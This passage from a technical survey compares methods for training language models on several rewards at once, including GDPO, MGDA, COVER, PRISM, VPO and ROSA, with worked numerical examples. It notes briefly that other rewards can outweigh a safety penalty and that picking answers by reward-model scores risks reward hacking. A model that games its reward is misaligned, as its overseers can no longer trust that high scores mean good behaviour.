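Both methods made the models far more concise and somewhat less accurate on AIME, and GDPO lost less accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gap, 6.3 points, is about two problems. Across all three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, GRPO in four, and they tied in one. GDPO broke the length limit less often in all 15. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

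The third experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write code. With two rewards, for tests passed and for length, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, for example 48.4% against 45.1% on Taco. Adding a third reward, for code that ran without errors, mostly removed this advantage. On CodeContests both methods then passed 65.6% of tests, though fewer of GDPO's programs failed to run (2.5% against 3.9%) or exceeded the length limit (15.8% against 19.3%).

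### Weights that failed to set priorities

In the mathematics task, designers normally care more about correct answers than short ones. The GDPO paper therefore kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. With either method, the share of overlong responses on AIME hardly changed at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. The paper attributes this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

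The weight's role as an exchange rate also helps explain the GRPO result. With a length weight of 0.5, exceeding the limit increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to meet that condition, since enforcing the limit lowered this model's AIME accuracy by only about 5 points overall.

In some groups, a reward's weight has no effect. Suppose four answers are all wrong and only one is short. GRPO gives the short one an advantage of +1.73 whether the length weight is 1 or 0.01, because the weight scales both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this cancellation in the training of language-model agents. In its experiments, the weight of an auxiliary prediction reward varied over a tenfold range, but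 the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend, and training collapsed at every weight.

GDPO applies its weights after the normalisation, so they don't cancel in this way. But, like MO-GRPO, it magnifies a reward that nearly every response earns. Suppose eight of 16 responses are correct and 15 are short.

| Length weight | GDPO advantage, correct but long | GDPO advantage, wrong but short |
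|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.87 | −0.74 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 | −0.87 |
| 0.25 | +0.03 | −0.94 |

At a weight of 0.5, training still discourages the correct long response slightly more than a wrong short one. A plain sum with equal weights would give the two the same score. This magnification may be why models trained with GDPO broke the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 mathematics comparisons.

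The paper's remedy is a *conditioned* reward, which rewards brevity only if the answer is correct. A short correct response then receives 2, a long correct one 1, and a wrong one 0. With this reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of its responses were too long. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% too long. Lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long responses, as expected. The conditioned reward is a non-linear function of correctness and length, and it gives correctness a priority that lowering the length weight in the original sum had failed to produce.

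### Comparisons by other researchers

In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with GDPO while testing their own method, which trains a model to produce varied answers. They used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The reward had five components, one for each of up to four supporting paragraphs and one for the final answer. They measured performance with best@3, the highest weighted reward among three sampled answers.

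| Responses per prompt in training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.741 | 0.737 |
| 24 | 0.763 | 0.765 |

Tripling the number of responses improved both methods by more than 0.02, while the choice of normalisation made almost no difference. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues conclude that differences in scale between the components were not the limiting factor for performance on this task.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, also found little difference between GRPO and GDPO when they trained newer Qwen3 models on tool calling. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.6% accuracy with GRPO and 68.9% with GDPO, and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 65.7% with GRPO and 64.6% with GDPO. At both sizes, the model trained with GDPO followed the format more often.

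*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, reports four failed attempts to use GDPO or variants of it. None beat a baseline that combined the rewards into a scalar and gave credit for other qualities only when the answer was correct. The plain version used five rewards, and the logs record the cause of its failure as a diluted correctness signal. One variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four attempts are weaker evidence against GDPO than four stable, completed runs would be. The book recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness, which agrees with GDPO's own experiments.

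The best weights may also change during training. *SAW* (2026) observed that, in the tool-calling task, the correctness reward levelled off quickly under GRPO while the format reward was still changing. The method therefore adjusts the weights according to the stage of training.

### When other rewards outvote safety

Normalising each reward separately gives safety about as much influence as any other reward, which may be too little. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a model to act as a caregiver in conversations with a simulated dementia patient. One of the five normalised rewards in their GDPO baseline recorded whether the caregiver did something dangerous, such as agreeing that the patient should take a second dose of medicine.

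If a share $q$ of the conversations in a group contain a violation, the normalised safety reward of each one is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} .$$

With one violation in ten conversations this is −3, so a dangerous conversation that scores +1 on each of the four other rewards still has a positive total. With five violations the penalty shrinks to −1, and with nine to −0.33. If all ten conversations are dangerous, safety contributes nothing. The penalty is therefore weakest when the policy is most dangerous. (The published formula for the baseline adds the violation flag instead of subtracting it, which would reward violations. The baseline became safer during training, so the code probably has the right sign.)

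T²-GRPO does not add the safety reward to the others. A conversation with a safety violation gets an advantage of −16 at every turn, whatever else it achieved. The other advantages come from ranks within the group and always lie between −5 and 5, so no dangerous conversation can outrank a safe one. Even a group in which every conversation is dangerous now produces a training signal.

| Method | Quality of care | Conversations with a violation |
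|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Most of the improvement in safety comes from the veto, while the improvement in care comes from using ranks and separate rewards for each turn of the conversation. Song and colleagues call the veto a hard constraint, but it is a large, fixed penalty during training, and violations still occur afterwards.

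### Combining gradients instead of rewards

The methods above combine the rewards and then compute one gradient. The alternative is to compute a gradient $g_k$ for each objective and then combine the gradients. This makes it possible to check whether an update would help one objective at another's expense.

Suppose the gradients of two objectives are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-3,1)$. Their sum is $(-2,1)$, and a step in this direction makes the first objective worse. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri developed around 2010, instead finds the shortest vector among the weighted averages of the gradients:

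$$d=\sum_k\alpha_k g_k,\qquad \alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha_k\ge0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k=1}\Big\|\sum_k\alpha_kg_k\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $d=(4\alpha_1-3,\;1-\alpha_1)$, which is shortest at $\alpha_1=13/17$, where $d=(1/17,\,4/17)$. This direction improves both objectives. The table compares the two directions for a step of length 0.1.

| Direction | Change in $J_1$ | Change in $J_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | −0.089 | +0.313 |
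| Shortest weighted average | +0.024 | +0.024 |

To see why this works in general, suppose that $d$ is the shortest weighted average and consider moving it slightly towards one of the gradients, $g_k$. The result is still a weighted average, so it can't be shorter than $d$. This requires

$$g_k\cdot d\;\ge\;\|d\|^2\quad\text{for every } k .$$

A small enough step along $d$ improves every objective unless $d$ is zero, in which case the policy is at a Pareto stationary point, where no direction improves all of them at once. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) applies this result to language models and rescales the gradients to manage the trade-offs between objectives.

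Like Quinton and Rey's aggregator, MGDA still chooses weights for the objectives and recomputes them at every step. The weights, 0.76 and 0.24 in the example, depend on the geometry of the gradients and not on how much the designer values each objective. A designer who valued the two equally would prefer the first row of the table, where the total gain is 0.22, to the second, where it is 0.05.

MGDA also gives more weight to objectives with small gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 10, the shorter one gets 99% of the weight. Multiplying a reward by ten therefore reduces its weight, whereas in a plain sum it would increase the reward's influence. An objective that has nearly stopped improving usually has a small gradient, so it can largely determine the update direction.

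Several newer methods don't require every step to improve every objective. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) directly to losses on preference data, without reward models. CAGrad searches near the average gradient for the direction that most improves the worst-off objective. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) lets an objective get worse temporarily if this may lead to a better compromise.

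Computing a separate gradient for each objective takes a lot of memory and computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) states that the computation grows with the number of parameters times the square of the number of objectives, and describes this as infeasible for large models. Its algorithm, PAMA, solves a similar shortest-vector problem using the rewards instead of the gradients, and the paper proves that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point.

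### When one objective improves and another declines

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tested whether such methods prevent some objectives from declining while others improve. It compared nine algorithms, but not GDPO. Five combine rewards, including a plain weighted sum, the smooth Chebyshev function and PAMA, and the other four, including MGDA, combine gradients. The main task was mathematics, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

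The study counts a run as showing *interference* if one objective falls below its peak by more than 15% of its range while another improves. It tested the nine algorithms and its own method on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. It occurred in 18 of the 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models but in only one of the ten on a Qwen3 model, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of algorithm.

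Training can also damage accuracy when accuracy is the only objective, so the study trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on each reward separately.

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.359 |

The model fell 0.059 from its peak when trained on the accuracy reward alone and 0.141 when trained on all three rewards, so most of the larger decline came from training on them together.

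MGDA did worst on this model, losing 0.42 from its peak accuracy. Its update is guaranteed not to harm any objective only when steps are small and gradients are exact, and training has only noisy estimates of the gradients. MGDA's heavier weighting of small gradients may also have contributed, because conciseness started at its maximum of 1 and had little room to improve. The study found interference even where the gradients did not strongly conflict, so methods that only resolve such conflicts may leave much of the interference in place.

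Its explanation is based on covariance. If one step of training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the average of reward $m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_m,s)=\eta\sum_j\lambda_j\operatorname{Cov}(r_m,r_j),$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the weights. A reward's covariance with itself is never negative, so it can decline only if it is negatively correlated with other rewards that have enough weight and variance.

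Suppose a model gives one of two responses with equal probability.

| Response | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful solution | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Quick guess | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.05. With $\eta=1$, average accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.45 in one step and to 0.12 in ten, while the average total rises throughout. Accuracy would rise instead if its weight were above 1.2.

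Real training fits this account only in part. When a Qwen2.5 model learned to follow instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and it ended slightly lower than it began. But in the mathematics task, accuracy had a negative covariance with the total on almost no prompts, and it still fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The study's explanation is that the law describes only a single step. That can't be the whole reason, because a law that predicted improvement at every step would also predict improvement overall. Real updates must differ from the idealised update, perhaps because all prompts share the same parameters and the tests use new prompts.

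The proposed remedy, COVER, keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between each reward and the advantage that training actually uses. If it falls below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises the weight of that reward:

$$\log\lambda_m\leftarrow\log\lambda_m+\eta_\lambda\max(0,\;c_m^*-\bar c_m).$$

COVER never lowers a weight, though raising one reduces the others' share of the total. It needs no separate gradients, so it adds almost no overhead. On the Qwen2.5 model, its best setting raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, averaged over three runs, and lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. The accuracy gain closed a little under half of the gap to training on accuracy alone.

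In that setting the covariance never reached its target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight was 74% of the total. The gain therefore came from a steadily rising weight and doesn't show that COVER can detect the right moment to intervene. COVER also reduced the loss of accuracy on the Qwen3 model and the decline in test results on a coding task. On a summarisation task, it didn't stop the model's summaries from shrinking from 44 tokens to about four. With a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the tested targets both reliably reduced the decline and ended above the plain weighted sum.

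### Projecting and limiting gradients

Mao and colleagues use gradients differently, in a system that picks out technical terms on shopping pages and explains them. Their method, MMPO, ranks the objectives by priority and builds a set of perpendicular directions from the gradients. The first direction follows the most important objective's gradient, and each later one keeps only the part of its gradient that is perpendicular to the earlier directions. If the matrix $U$ has these directions as its columns, MMPO computes

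$$c=U^\top g_{\text{sum}},\qquad g_{\text{update}}=Uc .$$

By itself, this doesn't change the update. The sum of the gradients already lies in the space that the directions span, so $Uc$ equals that sum. For example, the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-3,1)$ give the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with coordinates −2 and 1. The update is still $(-2,1)$, which harms the first objective.

The next step does change the update. MMPO adds reminders to the prompt, such as an instruction to be complete, and computes the resulting gradients. In each direction, it then clips the update to lie between the smallest and largest coordinates of these gradients. If the limits for the first direction were −0.5 and 1, the update would become $(-0.5,1)$, which would still harm the first objective, but less.

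The ablation results match this reading of the formulas.

| Method | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.6% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with the new directions | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| GRPO with the limits | 90.2% | 72.8% |
| GRPO with both | 93.4% | 74.6% |

All four rows use a reward model that gives smoother scores to rare terms. Without it, GRPO's completeness and accuracy were both below 5%, so the design of the rewards mattered more than any change to the gradients. The size of MMPO's advantage is also uncertain, because GRPO's completeness was roughly 84% in the main comparison but 59.6% in this table, which comes from a test on 1,000 products.

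In a two-week trial with online shoppers, sales through the feature were 5.1% higher with an MMPO-trained model than with DeepSeek-V3. The trial didn't include a model trained with GRPO or GDPO, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the way MMPO handles several objectives.

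## Postponing the choice of weights until after training

The methods described so far fix the trade-off between rewards before or during training. A developer can instead choose it after training, having seen what the model does, or let each user choose. Methods that postpone the choice still use scalars, because training requires one coefficient for every sampled response, but those scalars don't have to express the final trade-off.

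### Policies that take the weights as input

A *weight-conditioned policy*, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,w)$, takes the weights as input along with the state, so one network can behave differently for different users. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) gives the example of a virtual assistant that should be thorough about the weather but brief when it gives directions to a driver.

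The network predicts a vector $\mathbf Q(s,a,w)$ with one expected return per objective. Training draws the weights $w$ at random and ranks actions by the scalar $w\cdot\mathbf Q(s,a,w)$. Because the stored rewards are vectors, the same experience can train the network for many choices of $w$.

The network can also reuse what it learned under one set of weights for another. Suppose its best return from the next state is (3, 7) for weights of (0.8, 0.2), and (7, 3) for weights of (0.2, 0.8). Each return is better suited to the other weights. Under (0.8, 0.2), for example, (3, 7) is worth 3.8 and (7, 3) is worth 6.2. An ordinary update for (0.8, 0.2) would still use (3, 7), the return learned for those weights. Yang and colleagues choose the best return from those learned for all the weights they sampled, so their update uses (7, 3). With random weights on the video game Super Mario, their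 method earned about twice the utility of one without this step.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), writes the user's preference vector $p$ at the start of the prompt. It trains on a weighted sum of the objectives, with $p$ as the weights, and adds a penalty if the average reward vector $\bar r$ is too far from $p$ itself. Apart from PPO's clipping, the coefficient for a response while the penalty applies is

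$$\sum_k\big[c_1p_k-c_2(\bar r_k-p_k)\big]A_k ,$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage on objective $k$. MOC recomputes $c_1$ and $c_2$ with a shortest-vector rule like MGDA's, but applies it to these coefficients instead of the gradients, which makes it cheap.

The preference vector therefore sets both the relative weights of the rewards and target values for them. With $p=(0.7,0.3)$, average rewards of (0.2, 0.9) and $c_1=c_2=0.5$, the weights on the two advantages are 0.60 and −0.15. Training then pushes the second reward down, even where this does not raise the first. The target also depends on the scale of the reward models' scores, which is arbitrary unless a developer rescales them.

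MOC was trained on 11 preference vectors, spaced 0.1 apart. Reward models did all the scoring in the tests. On humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.8 for policies trained separately on five fixed weightings. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 10.2, compared with 9.3 for the best alternative. Its trade-offs followed the order of the requested preferences perfectly, but so did those of some simpler methods. MOC also worked for preferences it hadn't been trained on, but with two objectives, a new preference is never more than 0.05 from one used in training.

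Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues had less success with weight conditioning. Their maze task rewards reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava, and the step limit rules out visiting both the gold corner and the diamond corner. They listed the weights in the prompt and trained with GRPO. The best of three answers scored 0.205 on average, and neither sampling three more answers nor changing the weights in the prompt made a difference. A policy trained on random weights that it never saw reached 0.414, so ignoring the weights can't fully explain the low score. Each training maze came with only one set of weights, so the weight-conditioned policy had no chance to learn how different weights should change the route through the same maze.

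### Small sets of policies that cover all weights

A developer can also train several ordinary policies, each on its own weighted sum, and keep a few that cover every weighting reasonably well. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim and colleagues define such a *portfolio* precisely. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the weighted sum of a policy's expected rewards, minus any penalty for leaving the reference policy. A set $P$ is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximate portfolio if, for every $w$, it contains a policy $\pi$ with

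$$J_w(\pi)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\max_{\pi'}J_w(\pi')-\delta .$$

Suppose the available policies are A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (6, 6), with no penalty.

| Portfolio | Largest loss | Weight on the first objective at that point |
|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 0 or 1 |
| A and B | 17% | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | – |

Their algorithm, PALM, lays out a grid of weights, trains a policy only where the existing ones might fall short, and then removes any that have become redundant. It can often check that a policy is good enough without training a better one. For a fixed policy, $J_w$ is linear in the weights. The best achievable score is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Between two weightings where the best score is known, it therefore never rises above the straight line joining those scores. In the example, the best scores at weights of 0.5 and 1 are 6 and 10, so the best score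 at 0.75 is at most 8. A scores 7.5 there, within about 6% of this limit. If the tolerance is 10%, PALM doesn't need to train a policy for that weighting.

The guarantee depends on two precision settings, $\mu$ and $\alpha$. For $d$ rewards, PALM's portfolio satisfies

$$\varepsilon\le2\mu,\qquad \delta\le3d\alpha R_{\max}+2\mu f_{\max},\qquad |P|\le d\Big(2+\frac6\mu\log\frac1\alpha\Big)^{d-1},$$

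where $R_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the largest possible total reward and penalty in absolute value. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound allows 557 policies for two rewards and about 86 million for four. The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller.

| Task | Rewards | Weightings in the grid | Policies produced | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
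| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

At equal portfolio sizes, PALM generally covered the weights better than evenly spaced or random weightings did. But those baselines produced only as many policies as they kept, so the comparison doesn't show that PALM saves training. In the second and third tasks, the policies came from combining existing models as they generated text, which requires no training.

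The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy for each weighting. In practice, Kim and colleagues measure the loss relative to the best policy that their training procedure can produce. The guarantee also covers only weighted sums. A user who wants the lower of two scores to be as high as possible might prefer an unsupported policy, which a portfolio of this kind need not include.

Evenly spaced weights can produce redundant answers. For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a policy with weights of (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same answer as one with (0, 1). PALM instead chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30), which produced an answer unlike those at either extreme.

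### Separate policies combined token by token

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combine policies while the model generates its response. Their method, PRISM, trains one *positive policy* $\pi_k^+$ for each reward and a single *negative policy* $\pi^-$ that favours responses with at least one low reward. The combined policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{\prod_k\pi_k^+(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y\mid x)^\gamma},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1 .$$

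This extends the product of experts described earlier by dividing by a policy for bad behaviour. The user can change the weights $\alpha_k$ without retraining.

For each new token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' *logits*, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities, and subtracts the negative policy's weighted logits. Suppose token X's logit is 2 higher than token Y's under one positive policy, 1 lower under the other, and 1 higher under the negative policy. With positive weights $\alpha=(0.7,0.5)$ and negative weight $\gamma=0.2$, X's combined logit is $1.4-0.5-0.2=0.7$ higher than Y's. If these are the only two tokens, X gets a probability of 67%. Swapping the two positive weights reduces it to 52%.

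The formula for $\pi^*$ applies to whole responses, and combining logits only approximates it. Softmax normalizes the combined logits at each step separately, without accounting for the probabilities that the policies would assign to the possible continuations.

Each positive policy learns from the advantage on its own reward. The negative policy needs a scalar that combines all the rewards, for which PRISM uses

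$$c-\Big(\prod_{k=1}^N\sigma(A_k)\Big)^{1/N},$$

where $c$ is a constant. For advantages of (0, 0) the geometric mean is 0.50, but for (2, −2) it is 0.32, so one clear failure counts as bad behaviour even if another reward makes up for it in the average.

The separation is less complete than the formula implies. All the policies are versions of one language model, and a short learned prefix selects between them. Training any positive policy updates the model's shared parameters, so the policies' objectives can still conflict there. The combined policy also generates the training responses, so the weights used during training influence what each policy learns.

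On science questions, Liang and colleagues report that PRISM beat the strongest alternative by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points with three small models. The strongest alternative was GDPO for the first two models and GRPO on the summed rewards for the third. The score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both. With the first model, most of the lead came from format. On the harder benchmark, 81% of PRISM's responses had the correct format, compared with 26% of GDPO's, while accuracy was 33% for PRISM and 28% for GDPO. The 8.0-point lead appears to contain an error. One of PRISM's published averages is 58.45, but its three components average 47.62, which would reduce the lead to 2.6 points.

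PRISM and GDPO performed similarly on tool calling, scoring 95.2% and 93.8% for format, and 53.5% and 52.1% on the benchmark's own measure of accuracy. The weights worked as controls, since raising the weight on correctness, format or reasoning length gave the highest result for that quality among the three settings tested. With $N$ rewards, each token requires the computation and memory of $N+1$ policies, although running them in parallel limits the delay.

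### Training for a varied set of answers

*Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO), the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, trains a model to give several answers that suit different weights. The model writes $m$ answers in a single response, so each new answer can differ deliberately from those before it. The set of answers $S$ then receives the reward

$$R(S)=\mathbb E_w\Big[\max_{y\in S}\,w\cdot\mathbf r(x,y)\Big],$$

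where $w$ is drawn uniformly from all non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the experiments $m$ was 3, and VPO estimated the average from 100 random weightings. The result is one scalar for the whole set. GRPO turns it into an advantage and applies it to every token, including the tokens of answers that contributed nothing.

Consider three possible answers with rewards A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6).

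| Set | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| A, A | 0.50 |
| C, C | 0.60 |
| A, C | 0.68 |
| A, B | 0.75 |
| A, B, C | 0.76 |

Adding a response to the set raises the reward if it is better than the others under some weights, but repeating a response does not. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the set has room for all the supported responses, every optimal set contains all of them and therefore includes a best response for any weights. If it doesn't have room, an optimal set consists of $m$ different responses, and at least one optimal set contains only supported responses. The proof relies on each supported response being the only best one for some range of weights, so adding it to a set that lacks it raises the maximum throughout that range without lowering it elsewhere.

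The example also shows that postponing the choice can lead to a worse result. With room for two answers, the best set is A and B. If the designer already knows that the two rewards matter equally, the best score in this set is 0.5, while ordinary training with equal weights would find C, which scores 0.6.

The proposition also explains less about tasks that have a perfect answer. A program that passes every test is best under all weights, so it is the only supported response, and an optimal set needs no other response. Three of the four main tasks in the experiments, all but the maze, have perfect answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues offer a second explanation that fits those three better. Training on fixed weights discourages any answer that scores poorly under them, whereas VPO can reward that answer for doing well under other weights, so more strategies remain long enough to improve.

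The main experiments sampled 30 answers per prompt, scored them with the fixed weights GRPO had used in training, and recorded the highest score (best@30). Besides MuSiQue and the maze, they included EUREQA, where the model identifies a chain of hidden entities, and ToolRL, a test of tool calling.

| Task | GRPO | Best other method with fixed weights | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
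| Maze | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.236 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The third column shows the gains possible without a vector. On every task except EUREQA, the best method in that column trains on the highest scalar reward among several independent answers. On MuSiQue, this method achieved about 70% of VPO's improvement over GRPO. Random weights alone didn't help. GRPO with weights that varied between prompts and were hidden from the model also scored 0.728, as expected, because random weights average out in a weighted sum.

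In the maze, the untrained model had a higher best@30 (0.714) than any trained model. With only three answers, however, it scored 0.341 and VPO scored 0.512. Training made individual answers more reliable but removed some of the variety that helps when many answers are sampled, and VPO reduced this loss without eliminating it.

VPO is also worse when the user wants a single answer. In a separate MuSiQue experiment, single answers averaged 0.735 with GRPO and 0.663 with VPO. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GRPO solved more problems with one attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. VPO's advantage was clearest in a long search that fed test results back to the model over 200 rounds. On 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts, VPO kept finding new solutions after GRPO had levelled off.

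VPO brought no gain on UltraFeedback, where five scores from one reward model measure qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The average correlation between the scores was 0.95 for VPO's answers, so different weights mostly favoured the same answer. With one attempt, VPO scored 0.700, the same as the untrained model, while GRPO scored 0.741. With 50 attempts, VPO and GRPO were almost equal, at 0.776 and 0.779. High correlation doesn't always remove the benefit, since VPO still beat GRPO on ToolRL, where the correlation was 0.86 for VPO's answers.

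### Treating the reward function as uncertain

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this objective. The paper, mostly from Google DeepMind, replaces the random weights with a probability distribution $\rho$ over entire reward functions. These functions could represent different users, or different guesses about what one user wants. The method, ROSA (*Randomized Objectives, Set Actions*), samples $n$ separate answers to a prompt and maximises

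$$\mathbb E_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\rho}\Big[\max_i R(x,Y_i)\Big].$$

If $R=w\cdot\mathbf r$ with random weights $w$, this is VPO's objective, except that VPO writes its answers in sequence.

A separate reward distribution for each answer is not enough to calculate the chance that at least one of several answers is accepted. Suppose half of the reward functions accept answer A and half accept answer B. Offering both answers succeeds half of the time if the same functions accept both, but always succeeds if different functions accept each one.

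The scalar in ROSA measures how much an answer adds to the set. For each reward function, ROSA subtracts the maximum reward among the other answers from the maximum among all the answers. It averages these differences over the reward functions and uses the result as the answer's advantage.

| Answer | Score under $R_1$ | Score under $R_2$ | Average score | ROSA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
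| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Answer 2 gets the most credit because no other answer satisfies $R_2$. If two answers tie for the highest score, neither gets any credit, so learning can slow down when $n$ is large. Replacing the maximum with a smoother function reduces this problem.

GX-Chen and colleagues work out the optimal policy when each reward function accepts exactly one answer, different from all the others. If function $i$ has probability $\alpha_i$ and the policy gives its answer with probability $p_i$, the objective is

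$$\sum_i\alpha_i\big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big).$$

In this case $p_i$ is also the expected reward under function $i$, so the objective is a concave utility of average rewards, as in SER. The maximum over $n$ sampled answers is an unbiased estimate of this objective, which avoids the bias that usually affects SER gradients.

If the functions are equally likely, the optimal policy gives every answer equally often for any $n\ge2$. Otherwise, how often it gives each answer depends on $n$, for example when 80% of users accept only answer A and 20% accept only answer B.

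| Answers per prompt in training, $n$ | How often the optimal policy gives A | Chance that a single answer satisfies a random user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 5 | 59% | 55% |

GX-Chen and colleagues state that ROSA achieves diversity without sacrificing expected reward. This is true when all the reward functions are equally likely, but in this example, if each user sees only one answer, more diversity means fewer satisfied users.

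The first language-model experiment trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on mathematics problems. Each of four reward functions accepted correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was equally accurate overall. The longer answers were not necessarily more useful. In a published example, a short answer has 196 characters, and a long answer to the same question has 4,245 because it repeats the calculation several times and adds general remarks about complex numbers.

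A second experiment gave each problem eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer, and the model wasn't told which judges were right. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training and than two pessimistic effective rewards, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. But the setting strongly disadvantages pessimism. If the judges have different answers, no response satisfies all of them, so the minimum is always 0. When three of the eight accept a response, the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.11, which is lower than the 0 for a response that every judge rejects. ROSA suits this problem because a correct answer earns credit even if only one judge accepts it.

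### Who makes the final choice

With a weight-conditioned policy or PRISM, whoever sets the weights chooses the trade-off. Most users wouldn't know which numbers to enter, so He and colleagues suggest a separate module that translates ordinary instructions into a preference vector. The module would determine how much harmlessness to give up when someone asks for a funnier assistant. Yang and colleagues' agent can instead estimate hidden weights from the scalar rewards it receives on a new task.

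A portfolio of trained policies lets people examine each policy's behaviour before choosing one. Users could pick from a short menu, or a developer could test all the policies and select one for everybody. Testing five policies thoroughly is feasible, but nobody can test every setting of a continuous control.

VPO postpones only the choice of answer. In the experiments, the designer fixed the final weights in advance, and a search procedure picked the answer that scored highest under them. The search needs a way to score answers after training. Programmers often have tests for their code, but the MuSiQue score depends on the correct answer, which a person asking a real question doesn't know. A reward model could score the answers instead, but choosing the best of 30 by its scores would bring back the risk of reward hacking.

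ROSA's experiments also measured whether at least one of several answers was correct, which assumes that someone can recognise the correct one. A user who asks for only one answer gets one at random. In the example with $n=5$, a user from the majority would get the minority's answer 41% of the time.
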